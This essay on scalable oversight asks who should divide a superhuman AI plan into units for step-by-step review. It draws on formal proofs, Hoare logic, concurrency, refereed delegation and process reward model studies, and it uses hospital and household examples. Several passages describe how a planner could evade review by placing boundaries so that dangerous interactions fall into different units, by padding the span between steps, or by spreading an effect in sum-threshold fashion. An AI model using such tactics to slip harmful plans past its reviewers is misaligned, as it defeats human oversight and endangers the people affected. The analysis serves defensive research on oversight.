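# Who decides how a superhuman plan is divided into steps for review

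## Reviewing a plan step by step

Step-by-step review is a way of supervising an artificial intelligence (AI) system that proposes plans too large or too clever for a person to judge whole. Somebody divides the plan into pieces, a person or a weaker AI system judges each piece, and the plan goes ahead only if every piece passes. This is one of several methods that researchers call scalable oversight, in which weaker judges supervise stronger systems. Most published work on scalable oversight concerns answers and arguments, so its implications for plans often have to be inferred. The same plan can be divided in many ways, and a danger that is obvious in one division may be invisible in another, so it matters who divides the plan.

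### Plans that a reviewer cannot judge whole

A plan is roughly a set of actions, with some order among them, that someone has chosen in advance to reach a goal. In *Planning Agents*, the philosopher John Pollock separates planning, which is selecting the actions, from execution, which is performing them. Here, the planner is the system that proposes the plan, and the reviewer is the person or weaker system that must approve or reject it.

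A plan is superhuman, relative to a given reviewer, when that reviewer could not have produced it and cannot foresee its results unaided. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) gives an example from the board game Go. If AlphaZero shows a weaker player its best move, the player cannot judge it, because its merit depends on the whole tree of replies and counter-replies that could follow. In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) describe some tasks, such as setting economic policy or securing a large computer network, as "beyond human scale", meaning that one person can neither perform them nor understand the situation well enough to judge an agent that does. Waiting to see the outcome is a poor substitute for judgment, since they estimate that new data on a public transit system take ten years to arrive.

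A plan may be too large or too clever for a reviewer to judge, and dividing it into steps helps more obviously with size. A clever move in Go, for example, is already a single action, so dividing it further wouldn't make it easier to judge.

Any review requires that the plan exist before the action. Eric Drexler, writing at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, argues for building AI systems this way. In his "open agency" model, some AI models generate many proposals, others criticise them and help people choose, and still others carry out the chosen actions in small increments, under schedules and budgets. The model is meant for work such as building a factory or developing a drug. For tasks that need fast decisions, such as driving a car or playing a board game, he thinks a single agent may do perfectly well. The reviewer gets a written plan to compare with rival plans, and a reason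 to reject any plan that is poorly explained. Drexler cautions that although the written plan must make sense to the systems that will execute it, people may not be able to follow it. Separating the roles also does not make the reviewer more capable.

The separation also adds delay. Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988) pointed out that AI planning systems had typically built their plans before execution, for future conditions that the designers assumed were known and fixed. They added that the longer an agent deliberates, the more likely the world is to change in ways that undermine its assumptions. Review lengthens the wait before execution. A reviewer approves a plan for the conditions she expects, which may not hold when the plan is carried out.

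Reviewers are already strongly tempted to skip a full reading with systems that fall well short of superhuman planning. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that in October 2026, agents at OpenAI completed 46% of the research assignments that would take a person two to four hours without human intervention, up from 23% in March. For assignments of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%. The volume of work matters more than the length of each assignment. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports that each OpenAI researcher now runs the equivalent of 5.7 working days of agent labour per calendar day, eleven times as much as in May. Retracing one day of that work at its original speed would take a reviewer more than a working week.

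These are OpenAI's own estimates, and the company warned that its researchers may have changed which tasks they hand over. Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, using internal data from OpenAI and Google, that the tasks agents can manage in real work are far shorter than popular forecasts imply. He may be right about the forecasts, but a reviewer with many short pieces of work to read is still short of time.

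### What division is meant to buy

A plan is divided into steps in the hope that each step will be easier to judge than the whole. CeSIA's *Task Decomposition*, a textbook chapter on AI safety, gives the example of a reader who cannot check the summary of a long book but can check the summary of one chapter or, if that is still too much, of one page or paragraph. The chapter lists three requirements for a good division: the task can be divided until the pieces are simple enough, each piece can be handled without relying on the others, and the results can be combined into an answer to the original problem. For plans, independence looks like the hardest requirement to meet, because later actions usually depend on the results of earlier ones.

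In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) discuss AI-run safety research, much of which people judge badly. They hold that decomposition stays useful as long as people can judge each subtask correctly more easily than the main task, but they leave open whether this is true of the research they discuss. They also worry that judges may get every part right and still combine the parts into a wrong overall assessment. Suppose that ten research papers each give some evidence that a new AI system is safe, but all ten rest on the same doubtful assumption. A reader who counts them as ten independent pieces of evidence will be far too confident, even though no single paper contains a mistake. Bowkis and colleagues do not discuss the review of action plans, but there is little obvious reason to expect plans to fare better, since their steps can share assumptions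 in the same way and can also affect one another.

The best-known proposals for supervising strong systems all depend on dividing the work. In iterated amplification, which Christiano and colleagues published in October 2018, a person splits a hard question into subquestions, copies of the current AI system answer them, and the person combines the answers. The system then learns to produce the combined answer directly. In debate, which Irving and colleagues proposed in May 2018, two AI systems argue against each other before a human judge, who follows one line of the dispute instead of the whole tree of possible arguments. In step-by-step supervision, also known as process supervision, people grade each step of a model's reasoning as well as, or instead of, its final answer. Lightman and colleagues gave this method its standard form in 2023.

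The survey *Large Language Model Alignment* (Shen, Jin and colleagues, 2023) contrasts factored cognition with process supervision. Factored cognition, which amplification builds on, breaks thought into small, mostly independent tasks, while process supervision works with sequential steps that depend on one another. A plan looks much more like a sequence of dependent steps.

None of these proposals is mainly about approving plans, and applying them to plans changes more than it may seem. Irving and colleagues briefly consider systems that act on the world, such as robots, and would hold one debate per action for them. Christiano and colleagues use the example of comparing two transit designs, where an imagined reviewer asks which design is more useful, which costs less and what risks each one carries. These questions divide the judgment but leave the design whole, since the question about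 cost covers every line and station. Grouping the steps of a plan and judging each group separately is a different operation, so a good result for one method does not necessarily carry over to the other.

In the same paper, Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that solving the pieces of an interesting problem independently can be much less efficient than treating the problem as a whole. They expect that a trained system may work quite differently from the human decomposition that trained it, and they count this flexibility as an advantage. But it can make review harder, because a strong planner may produce a plan that doesn't divide naturally into steps, and someone then has to decide how to divide it.

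### One small plan, four divisions

Suppose that Ana and Ben are about to leave their house for two weeks in July. Their plan lists six steps.

| Step | When | Where | Who | Resource |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Put the leftover food in the freezer | Friday | Kitchen | Ana | Electricity |
| 2. Fill the trays under the plants | Friday | Kitchen | Ben | Water |
| 3. Drive the dog to the kennels | Friday | Away | Ben | Car |
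| 4. Turn off the water at the main | Saturday | Cellar | Ana | Water |
| 5. Switch off the power at the fuse box | Saturday | Cellar | Ben | Electricity |
| 6. Drive to the airport | Saturday | Away | Ana | Car |

A *step* is the smallest action that the plan lists. Switching off the power is one step, even though Ben must walk downstairs and open the fuse box to do it, because the plan doesn't list those actions separately. A *unit* is a group of one or more steps that a reviewer judges together. A *decomposition* is a division of the whole plan into units, and a *boundary* is the line between two units. *Granularity* is how finely the decomposition divides the plan. It can range from one unit containing all six steps to six units of one step each.

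Each column after the first divides the plan differently. Dividing by time gives a Friday unit (steps 1, 2 and 3) and a Saturday unit (steps 4, 5 and 6). Dividing by place gives the kitchen (1 and 2), the cellar (4 and 5) and the journeys (3 and 6). Dividing by person gives Ana steps 1, 4 and 6 and Ben the rest. Dividing by resource pairs 1 with 5, 2 with 4 and 3 with 6. All four are sensible ways to organise a household, but they are only four of the 203 ways to group six steps. Ten steps can be grouped in 115,975 ways.

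A *local check* is a reviewer's judgment of one unit without seeing the others. Freezing the leftovers would pass any local check that did not also cover the fuse box, and switching off the power would pass any that did not cover the freezer. Together, the two steps leave Ana and Ben with a freezer full of rotten food. This is an *interaction*, an effect that steps have jointly but none has alone. Dividing the plan by time, place or person separates step 1 from step 5, and only dividing it by resource lets the same reviewer see both. Of the 203 possible groupings, 151 keep them apart.

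A unit may also carry an *interface*, a statement of the conditions it relies on and the effects it leaves behind. A good interface for the kitchen unit would include the condition that the freezer has power until the couple return. A reviewer of the cellar unit who reads that line can catch the conflict without studying the rest of the kitchen unit. If the interface includes only that the food is out of the way and the plants have water, she will miss the conflict, even though both statements are true. Interfaces can therefore make up for a badly placed boundary, provided their writers include the condition that turns out to matter.

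### The choice of division

There are at least five possible answers to who divides the plan. The planner is the default, since it writes the plan and so has already settled what counts as a step. An opponent, meaning a second system with a reason to find fault, could instead choose the steps or contest the planner's choice. The reviewer could choose them, much as the person in iterated amplification decides which subquestions to ask. A fixed rule could also divide the plan, so that no one has to choose at the time of review. In a 2021 experiment by Wu and colleagues, which CeSIA describes, a fixed algorithm cut books into chunks to be summarized, and holding one debate per action is a similar rule. Finally, the division could be drawn at random, so that the planner cannot know it when writing the plan. These options can also be combined, for instance by letting the reviewer redraw a division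 the planner proposes.

To see what hangs on the choice, it helps to write out the inference that a reviewer makes when she approves a plan because all its units have passed:

1. The reviewer has approved every unit.
2. Any unit that the reviewer approves is harmless taken by itself.
3. If every unit is harmless taken by itself, the whole plan is harmless.
4. Therefore, the whole plan is harmless.

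A more expert reviewer, or one with more time, makes premise 2 more believable but not premise 3, which concerns the decomposition. In the case of Ana and Ben, premise 3 is false for the divisions by time, place and person, however carefully anyone studies the separate units. Under the division by resource, a competent reviewer rightly rejects the unit that contains the freezer and the fuse box, so the inference does not apply.

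Premise 3 is trivially true if the whole plan is treated as one step. But the reviewer then has to judge a plan that she cannot judge, so nobody has reason to believe premise 2. Dividing the plan more finely tends to make premise 2 easier to defend and premise 3 harder. An intermediate division may make both credible, but finding it seems to require some knowledge of which steps affect which others. For a superhuman plan, the party most likely to have that knowledge is the planner, whose work is under review.

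## How far proofs and plans fix their own steps

Mathematicians have almost as much freedom in dividing a proof into steps as planners have in dividing a plan. Formal proofs are still safer to review in pieces than plans are, because the author's choice of steps does no harm in a formal proof.

### The freedom to rearrange a proof

A lemma is an intermediate result that an author proves once and may then use many times. In 1935 Gerhard Gentzen gave a procedure for removing the lemmas from any proof in the systems of logic he had devised. Logicians call his theorem cut elimination, after the "cut" rule that allows a proof to rely on a lemma. So a proof that divides neatly at its lemmas can be converted into a proof of the same conclusion without those divisions.

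A proof rewritten without lemmas may be far too long to read. Suppose that a theorem uses lemma 20 twice, lemma 20 uses lemma 19 twice, and so on down to lemma 1. With lemmas, the proof consists of 21 short arguments. If the author writes out each lemma wherever it is needed, the argument for lemma 1 appears 2^20 times, or just over a million. Removing lemmas by cut elimination can lengthen a proof much more. In the late 1970s, Richard Statman and Vladimir Orevkov independently found families of theorems whose shortest lemma-free proofs grow faster than any fixed stack of exponentials.

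Authors and readers also choose how detailed a proof is. In the 1990s the computer scientist Leslie Lamport recommended that mathematicians write proofs as numbered hierarchies, in which each step is proved by smaller steps that may have proofs of their own. Readers go down a level only when a step isn't obvious to them, so an expert may read five steps of a proof where a student reads two hundred.

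Logicians do not agree on when two texts contain the same proof. Dag Prawitz suggested that two derivations express the same proof if removing their detours through lemmas leaves them in the same form. On that view, the 21 short arguments and the version with a million repetitions are one proof, which few mathematicians would accept, since they could read only one of them. The proposal has a worse problem in classical logic, where removing a lemma can produce quite different lemma-free proofs, depending on where one starts. An example due to Yves Lafont shows that treating these as equal would make all proofs of a given statement equal.

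A formal proof partly fixes its own steps. Once the author has chosen a system of rules, every line must be an axiom or follow from earlier lines by one of the rules, and the author must name the rule and the lines. The proof therefore includes a complete record of which lines depend on which. Ana and Ben's plan has an order, but nobody had to write down that the leftovers depend on the fuse box.

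### The first false line

Reviewers can divide a formal proof however they like because each line records which earlier lines it depends on. Suppose the axioms are true and the conclusion is false. Then some line is the first false one. The lines it cites come earlier, so they are all true, and the inference from them is invalid. Whoever checks that line will be checking an invalid inference, whatever else is in her unit. So if the axioms are true and every inference is valid, the conclusion is true.

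A bad division of a formal proof can still waste reviewers' time, but it doesn't affect soundness. Suppose that line 2 follows from line 1, and line 3 from line 2, and that one reviewer gets lines 1 and 3 while another gets line 2. Each has to take something from the other on trust, and they waste time passing lines back and forth. Their reliance on each other isn't circular, because lines cite only earlier lines. (Reviewers who ignored the order of the lines would lose this protection, because line 1 could then rest on line 2 and line 2 on line 1.) If they check every line competently, they reach the same verdict as they would under any other division. For formal proofs, it is a theorem that the whole is fine if every unit is, which is the counterpart of premise 3.

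If a conclusion follows from some premises, it still follows when more are added, so nothing on line 40 of a proof can undo line 12. An action in a plan, however, can make an earlier fact false. The freezer had power when Ana put the food in, but it no longer does once someone switches the power off.

Arguments in ordinary language lie between the two cases. They rarely state everything they rely on. Researchers who study debate have also found obfuscated arguments, which are known to contain an error that neither side can locate.

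### What a plan needs for the same guarantee

A plan can have something like a first false line, a step that turns an acceptable state into an unacceptable one. Someone who goes through Ana and Ben's plan in order, keeping track of the state of the house, will find it at step 5, switching off the power. To recognise it, a reviewer must know what the earlier steps have done to the house. In the 1960s, computer scientists worked out how to pass on that kind of knowledge for programs, which are plans that a machine carries out.

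In 1969 Tony Hoare, building on work by Robert Floyd, introduced a kind of statement that computer scientists now write as {P} A {Q}. It means that if condition P is true before action A, and A finishes, then condition Q is true afterwards. His rule for two actions in sequence is:

> From {P} A {Q} and {Q} B {R}, infer {P} A; B {R}.

One reviewer can check A and another can check B without either seeing the other's action. They only need to share Q, which A must bring about and B may rely on.

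Suppose A is putting the leftovers in the freezer, B is switching off the power, and R is the condition that the food is still good when the couple return. If Q is "the food is in the freezer and will spoil without power", the reviewer of B can see that {Q} B {R} is false. If Q is only "the fridge is empty", she cannot establish R, because nothing in Q concerns the food. A strict reviewer would then withhold approval and ask for more information, while a lax one would assume that the food is safe somewhere and pass B. Q must therefore include everything B depends on to bring about R. If the reviewers are strict, an omission from Q can make them refuse a harmless plan, but never approve one that fails to bring about R.

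The rule offers no such protection when somebody leaves something out of R. Suppose the couple ask only that the fridge be empty and the power off. Both checks succeed and the rule's conclusion is correct, but the food still rots. Hoare's rule turns the review of a plan into a kind of proof, but that proof establishes only R, so reviewers can rely on it to protect the food only if somebody thought of the food when writing R. This is a serious limitation for superhuman plans, whose worst dangers may be ones that no reviewer would think to list.

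Two smaller cautions about programs also apply to plans. The notation covers only actions that finish, so {P} A {Q} is true of a drive to the kennels that never ends, whatever Q is. Hoare's rule for changing a stored value fails when two names refer to the same value. A plan has a similar problem if one unit refers to "the kitchen sockets" and another to "circuit 3", and nobody notices that these are the same wires.

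### Two withdrawals from one account

Hoare's sequencing rule applies when one action follows another, but not when two people or two programs act at the same time. Susan Owicki took up this case in her 1975 doctoral thesis at Cornell, which David Gries supervised. Their method starts with a separate proof for each program, with conditions attached to its actions. It then requires *interference freedom*, which means that no action of one program may falsify a condition that the other's proof relies on. To test this, one checks every action of each program against every condition in the other's proof. Two programs with 50 actions and 50 conditions each need 5,000 checks.

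A bank account shows why the requirement is necessary. The balance is 100, and two withdrawals of 30 arrive together, so it should end at 40. Each withdrawal reads the balance, subtracts 30 and writes back the result. If both read the balance before either writes, both write back 70, and the balance ends at 70 instead of 40.

| Moment | Withdrawal X | Withdrawal Y | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | reads 100 | | 100 |
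| 2 | | reads 100 | 100 |
| 3 | writes 70 | | 70 |
| 4 | | writes 70 | 70 |

The bank has paid out two withdrawals of 30, but the balance has fallen only from 100 to 70. Programmers call this a lost update. Each withdrawal correctly followed its instructions, which were to read the balance and then write the new one, and each would have been fine alone. The two reads and two writes can be interleaved in six ways, and four of them end at 70. The balance ends at 40 only if one withdrawal finishes before the other begins.

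The test for interference detects the fault. Between its read and its write, withdrawal Y depends on the balance still being the number it read, and withdrawal X's write makes this false.

If the plan lists each withdrawal as a single step, there are only two orders to consider, and both end at 40. Even a perfectly careful reviewer who examines the two steps together will approve the plan. In the freezer case, a different boundary would have put the two conflicting steps before the same reviewer. Regrouping can't help here, because the fault is inside the steps.

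Programmers can find out what counts as one step. The hardware determines which operations nothing can interrupt, such as reading a single memory location, and a programmer can lock an account so that a whole withdrawal becomes indivisible. Plans in general have no such fixed unit. Whoever writes the plan decides whether "transfer the funds" is one step or twelve, and a planner who wanted to hide an interaction could start by writing longer steps.

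The test for interference is not local either, because it requires the actions of one program and the conditions of the other. As a remedy, Cliff Jones proposed in 1981 that each part have a stated interface covering the interference it can tolerate and the interference it may cause. Even specialists can leave something out. Owicki and Gries also offered a rule for proving that loops end, and Krzysztof Apt and colleagues later showed that its interference test omitted a fact the proof relied on.

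### Settling a dispute by halving

The choice of boundary hardly matters for one kind of long action sequence, a calculation handed to several servers. *Refereed delegation of computation* (Canetti, Riva and Rothblum, 2013) considers a client with a weak computer who doesn't trust any of the servers, and shows that the client can determine the correct answer as long as at least one server is honest.

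The basic method is a binary search for a step at which two parties diverge. Suppose they have run the same million-step computation from the same starting state and report different answers. A referee asks both for the state of the machine after step 500,000. If their answers match, the parties diverge in the second half, and if not, they have already diverged in the first. She keeps halving the remaining stretch in the same way. After about 20 halvings (2^20 is 1,048,576), she has a single step before which the parties agree and after which they disagree. She runs that step herself to see who is wrong. The parties can send short fingerprints of the states so that she doesn't have to compare the machine's whole memory each time.

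The referee can cut at any boundary, not just the middle one. If she always cut 30% of the way along, she would still find the step, in about 39 rounds at worst. This works because both parties have a record of the machine's full state at each boundary (in Hoare's terms, a Q that leaves nothing out), and the earlier steps can affect the later ones only through that state.

No planner can supply the full state of the world on Friday at midnight. Even if one could, a referee could not try one disputed action and then undo it. Halving also doesn't settle disputes between parties who agree about all of a plan's effects but differ about whether they are acceptable. The method should carry over best to plans that run entirely inside a computer, such as a series of changes to a company's software that engineers can first try on a copy.

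Theorists have since extended the method from checking computations to judging AI models. In *Refereed Learning* (2025), a learner assesses models whose workings she cannot see. Two powerful, competing provers, one of them honest, help her do this much more accurately and efficiently. But the models are still fixed objects, and nothing in the world changes while the provers argue about them.

### Where to cut a chain of reasoning

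The guarantees so far depend on the checker judging each piece correctly. Real checkers make mistakes, so a poor division may make the review less accurate as well as more work. Some evidence comes from process reward models, which are AI models that grade another model's reasoning step by step, as people once did by hand.

Developers mostly split reasoning at line breaks or at set markers such as the word "Step". *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) reports that the field has no principled way to determine where a thought begins and ends, and that graders sometimes mark down valid steps only because the cut fell in an awkward place. In *StepWiser*, Xiong, Zhao and colleagues (2025) give an example from a problem about complex numbers, where a blank line separates the words that introduce an equation from the equation itself, so a grader has to score each half of the thought separately.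 They train the model that writes the reasoning to mark off chunks, each with a single purpose. This produces more sensible steps, but it also lets the system under review decide how its own work is divided.

The choice of rule can change the number of steps severalfold. *Chain-of-Thought Entropy as a Reliability Signal* (2026) prompted models to put each step on its own line, but its preregistered rule split the text at blank lines. Splitting at blank lines gave a median of 2 units per solution for Mistral, while splitting at every line break gave 8. For another model, the medians were 7 and 25. The study was about a measure of the models' uncertainty and did not use a trained grader, but the same discrepancy would affect a grader that relied on such rules.

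In *The Bidirectional Process Reward Model*, Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2025) tested how changes to step boundaries affect graders. They merged some steps, split others and inserted noise in solutions from ProcessBench, a set of 3,400 test cases in which experts have marked the first wrong step of a mathematical solution, if there is one. An ordinary grader, which sees only the earlier steps when it scores a step, became 7.52% worse on average at finding the first error or recognising a flawless solution. In the worst case, its score fell from 50.7 to 44.7. A grader that also read the steps in reverse order became 5.24% worse. The noise presumably accounts for part of both losses, so moving the boundaries alone may do less damage.

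In *AdaptiveStep*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025) found even smaller effects on a different task. Their method cuts a solution at the points where the model writing it is least confident of its next word. In mathematical solutions, only 2.7% of these points were line breaks, so the usual rule of cutting at line breaks misses nearly all of them. They then tested whether their graders and two earlier ones, Math-Shepherd and ER-PRM, could pick a correct solution from 64 candidates. Each grader scored the solutions once at its usual points and once at five random positions.

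| Grader | Usual scoring points | Accuracy at usual points (%) | Accuracy at random points (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdaptiveStep, built on Llama | Low confidence | 90.45 | 90.22 |
| AdaptiveStep, built on Mistral | Low confidence | 85.82 | 86.96 |
| Math-Shepherd | Line breaks | 86.50 | 86.20 |
| ER-PRM | Line breaks | 88.70 | 87.71 |

No grader's accuracy changed by more than about 1.1 points, and one grader did better with random positions than with its own. Differences this small could easily be due to chance. The two experiments may not be directly comparable, but choosing among complete solutions seems more forgiving than locating an error, because a grader can pick the right solution without knowing exactly where the others go wrong. Reviewing a plan is probably closer to locating an error, since there may be only one plan to review.

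ProcessBench tests exactly that ability, and there the disturbed boundaries did measurable harm.

There may be no single best step size. *Rethinking Optimal Verification Granularity for Compute-Efficient Test-Time Scaling* (2025) found that the best granularity depends on the ability of the model writing the solutions, the difficulty of the task and the computing power available. *Segment-Aligned Policy Optimization for Multi-Modal Reasoning* (2026) found that, when training models to reason, cutting at points of uncertainty worked better than cutting at line breaks. *Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning* (2025) tried cutting by sentences, line breaks and explicit tags, with several ways of rewarding each step, but none gave a useful training signal. Because that study also varied the rewards, the failure may not have been due to the boundaries.

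It is also less clear what a verdict on a larger unit means. *Towards Hierarchical Multi-Step Reward Models for Enhanced Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) merges only two consecutive steps at a time, because a group of four might contain one good step, two bad ones and a neutral one, which would be hard to label consistently. Even single steps can be hard to judge separately. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) applies each label to everything up to and including a step, on the grounds that later steps inherit an earlier mistake and are then neither clearly right nor clearly wrong.

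Graders of this kind therefore see at least the earlier steps, so their checks are not strictly local. A bad boundary would probably cause more trouble for a reviewer who saw only her own unit. But seeing the other steps does not guarantee that a grader will catch an error. In one solution that Zhang and colleagues discuss, step 1 correctly works out that a sequence begins 1, 3, 7, 15, and step 2 guesses that its general formula is 2n − 1. The ordinary grader gave this guess full marks. It could have caught the error without looking ahead, because the formula gives 5 for the third term and step 1 had already given 7, but Zhang and colleagues blame its inability to look ahead.

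## Dangers that no single reviewed unit contains

A hospital can run its intensive care unit on any one of three power sources: the public grid, a diesel generator or batteries. An AI system proposes a twelve-step plan for renewing the hospital's electrical equipment, with one step per day. Four reviewers each judge three consecutive steps.

| Unit | Steps | Power source lost |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1. Order generator parts. 2. Hire a crane. 3. Send the generator away for two weeks | Generator, days 3 to 16 |
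| B | 4. Clear the battery room. 5. Repair its ventilation. 6. Take delivery of new batteries | None |
| C | 7. Disconnect the old batteries for a week. 8. Remove them. 9. Build new racks | Batteries, days 7 to 13 |
| D | 10. Deliver a new main switch. 11. Turn off the grid supply for an hour to fit it. 12. Label the switch | Grid, one hour on day 11 |

Unit A takes the generator offline, unit C the batteries, and unit D the grid. Each unit passes review because the other two sources can carry the load. Each reviewer is right about her own unit, and even two of these outages at once would be tolerable. But for one hour on day 11 all three sources are out, and patients die because there is no power.

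Every worker did the job correctly and no equipment broke. The engineer Nancy Leveson has long argued that accidents can happen even when no component has failed, and *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) applies her argument to AI. On this view, engineers can't learn how the whole system will behave in use by testing each component against its specification.

### Order and span

The *order* of an interaction is the smallest number of steps that must combine to produce it. The hospital interaction has order 3, because any two of the outages are harmless. The interaction that spoiled the food in Ana and Ben's freezer had order 2.

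The *span* of an interaction is the distance between its first and last step. In the hospital it is 8, from step 3 to step 11. Span matters when each unit is a run of consecutive steps, because a run that includes both step 3 and step 11 must be at least nine steps long. If the hospital gives every reviewer a run of the same length, only the undivided plan keeps the three outages together. Runs of one, two, three, four or six steps all separate them. If the runs may differ in length, 8 of the 2,048 ways to cut the plan keep steps 3 to 11 in one run.

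Span, the distance between the interacting steps, is easier to overcome than order, the number of steps that interact. A hospital that grouped steps by their effect on the power supply would put steps 3, 7 and 11 in one unit, however far apart they were. But a reviewer who sees only two steps cannot see an interaction among three, however the steps are grouped. A planner can also lengthen the span without changing the order by adding harmless steps in between, and it might deliberately place the boundaries so that the outages fall in different units.

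### Small effects that add up

Interactions arise in at least three ways, which I will call accumulation, loss of redundancy, and enabling or undoing.

Accumulation occurs when effects that are each within a limit exceed it together. Suppose a factory plans ten discharges of waste into a river on the same day, each 15% of the river's daily limit. Together they make 150%. It takes seven discharges to exceed the limit, since six total 90% and seven total 105%, so the interaction is of order 7. If two reviewers judge five discharges each, both see a total of 75% and approve.

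Any seven of the ten discharges together break the limit, so no particular discharge is to blame. There are 120 such sets of seven, and the factory could make the plan legal by cancelling any four discharges. A reviewer who checks each discharge separately will correctly conclude that none of them is the dangerous one.

Small effects often add up without anyone intending it, but someone can also arrange this deliberately. A *sum-threshold attack* spreads an effect over many small actions, each below the level at which anyone would notice or object. For example, a messenger who passes on a list of 100 measurements might want their total to be higher. Adding 100 to one measurement would be obvious, but adding 1 to each raises the total by the same amount, and no single number looks wrong if the measurements normally vary randomly by about 1.

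The recipient can still catch the messenger if she knows what total to expect. Independent random errors partly cancel out, so the total of 100 such measurements typically varies by only about 10, and an excess of 100 is far too large to be chance. But it is hard to know which total to check, because a messenger who raised half the numbers and lowered the other half could shift the difference between the two halves without changing the overall total. Financial auditors must similarly consider whether errors in a company's accounts that are each too small to matter are serious in aggregate.

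### Safeguards that disappear one at a time

The hospital's plan is a case of *loss of redundancy*, in which several steps each remove one safeguard. A polluted river gets gradually worse, so measuring it after the fifth discharge gives some warning. In the hospital, the lights stay on even after the generator and the batteries are removed, so someone who watched only whether intensive care had power would see no change until step 11.

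Extra safeguards can make this kind of danger harder to find. If the hospital bought a fourth power source, it would be better protected against a chance failure, but the fatal interaction would be of order 4, so fewer ways of dividing the plan would give one reviewer all four outages to review together. Each reviewer would also have more reason to approve a single outage, since three other sources would seem to be available. The fourth source would still be worth having, but it would do little to protect the hospital from a plan that switches off all four.

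### Conditions that other steps rely on

A step can also create a condition that matters to another step, which is called *enabling*. For example, a plan might give a visiting engineer a temporary password to part of the hospital's network, and later move patient records to that part. *Undoing* is when a step destroys a condition that matters to another step, as when Ben switches off the power that the freezer needs.

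Planning researchers use *causal links* to describe precisely how one step can undo what another has done. A causal link, introduced in 1977 in Austin Tate's planning program NONLIN, records that one step (the producer) supplies a condition that another step (the consumer) needs. A third step *threatens* the link if it would make the condition false and could come between the two. Programs called partial-order planners use these links and leave the order of steps open wherever they can, so they have to consider every position that a step might take.

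Ben needs running water to fill the plant trays in step 2, and the water was already on when the plan began, so the starting state is the producer and step 2 is the consumer. Turning off the water at the main, step 4, threatens this link unless it happens after step 2, so a partial-order planner would add that constraint. Another standard repair is to move the threatening step before the producer, but nothing can come before the starting state. Neither repair saves the food in the freezer, which needs power until the couple return. The planner would have to change the plan, perhaps by adding a step to give the leftovers to a neighbour.

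Many planners begin with broad steps, such as "overhaul the generator", and expand them into smaller ones later. Each expansion can introduce new threats. The smaller steps may destroy conditions that existing links depend on, or require conditions that steps already in the plan threaten. For this reason, the program that Young, Pollack and Moore described in *Decomposition and Causality in Partial-Order Planning* in 1994 checks for threats after every expansion instead of waiting until the plan is complete.

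A reviewer who approves a broad step has not ruled out harmful interactions among its details. Steps 7 and 11 of the hospital's plan do no harm if engineers overhaul the generator on site and can restart it within a minute, but the plan is fatal if they send the generator away.

Good planners may also link units to make a plan more efficient. Young and colleagues give the example of a traveller from Pittsburgh who wants to visit a friend in Santa Fe and bring him a gift. The airport has good shops, so a single taxi ride can serve both the journey and the gift. This improves the plan, and Young and colleagues want planners to find such savings. But a reviewer who sees only the steps of the journey might propose a train instead, without knowing that this would cancel the gift.

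### What a full check would cover

A reviewer who suspects an interaction but doesn't know which steps are involved could examine every pair of steps, and then every group of three. A plan of *n* steps has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs and *n*(*n* − 1)(*n* − 2)/6 groups of three.

| Steps in the plan | Pairs | Triples |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 66 | 220 |
| 1,000 | 499,500 | 166,167,000 |

Each of the hospital's four units contains three pairs of steps and one triple, so together the reviewers see 12 of the plan's 66 pairs and 4 of its 220 triples. Checking the other 54 pairs wouldn't reveal the danger, because every pair in this plan is tolerable. The reviewers would have to find the one fatal triple among the 216 that none of them has seen. If the units were drawn at random, one of them would sometimes contain that triple.

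One person can check every triple of steps in a 12-step plan in an afternoon. With 1,000 steps, at one minute each, a full-time reviewer would need about four years to check every pair and nearly 1,400 years to check every triple. Finding an interaction of order 7, like the one in the river, would be hopeless this way because 1,000 steps contain about 194 quadrillion groups of seven.

These figures overstate the work of reviewing an ordinary plan. The steps in most triples have nothing to do with each other, and a competent reviewer would quickly dismiss the combination of the crane, the ventilation and the labels. With a superhuman plan, she may not know which combinations she can safely ignore.

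Reviewing a group of steps without the rest of the plan can also mislead her. Suppose the plan had included a step returning the generator on day 9. Steps 3, 7 and 11 would still look fatal as a group, but the whole plan would be safe. If someone then deleted that step, the shorter plan would kill patients. So a reviewer can't assume that a safe plan stays safe when steps are removed.

Computers can do much of this searching. A plan of 1,000 steps has roughly a billion combinations of a producer, a consumer and a possible threat, which a machine can check. But a program can find only the threats that follow from the effects somebody has described. If the only effect listed for step 11 is that the grid supply goes off, a simple test finds no conflict with the condition that intensive care has power, because turning off the grid removes that power only when the other two sources are already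 out. More advanced planners can represent effects that depend on circumstances, but someone still has to specify the dependence.

### Dangers that nobody would recognise

The search is worthwhile only if the reviewer would recognise the danger when she saw the right steps together. In the hospital's case, anyone who read steps 3, 7 and 11 side by side, with their dates, would object.

Reviewers can miss some dangers even when they see the steps together, because they don't know how the steps interact. In the late 1980s, a doctor who saw a prescription for both terfenadine, a hay fever drug, and ketoconazole, an antifungal, would have had little reason to worry. By the early 1990s, doctors knew that ketoconazole slows the breakdown of terfenadine, which can then build up and fatally disturb the rhythm of the heart, so seeing both drugs on the same page in 1995 would have alerted a doctor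 to the danger.

How a plan is divided matters only for dangers that the reviewer could recognise. A better division could have saved the hospital's patients, but no division would have helped the doctor of 1988 recognise something that medicine had yet to discover. A danger counts as recognisable if the reviewer would spot it when shown only the steps that produce it. Showing her the whole plan isn't a fair test, because she might overlook three outages among 1,000 steps and still recognise them at once on a short list.

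Nobody knows how many of the dangers in superhuman plans would be of each sort. If most were like the drugs in 1988, it would matter much less who chose the units, and reviewers would gain more from learning how the world works than from dividing the plan differently.

### Safe parts and unsafe wholes

A property *composes* if the whole has it whenever all the parts do. A machine built from steel parts is made of steel, but a machine built from parts light enough to carry may be too heavy to carry. Safety does not compose, as the hospital example shows, and several recent papers make the same point about AI systems.

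Spera (2026) proves in *Safety is Non-Compositional* that two agents can be safe separately but unsafe together. In the paper's small example, each agent has one of two capabilities, and having both unlocks something forbidden. Spera acknowledges that similar results are old in logic and computer security. The paper's contribution is to apply them to AI agents that combine tools and services.

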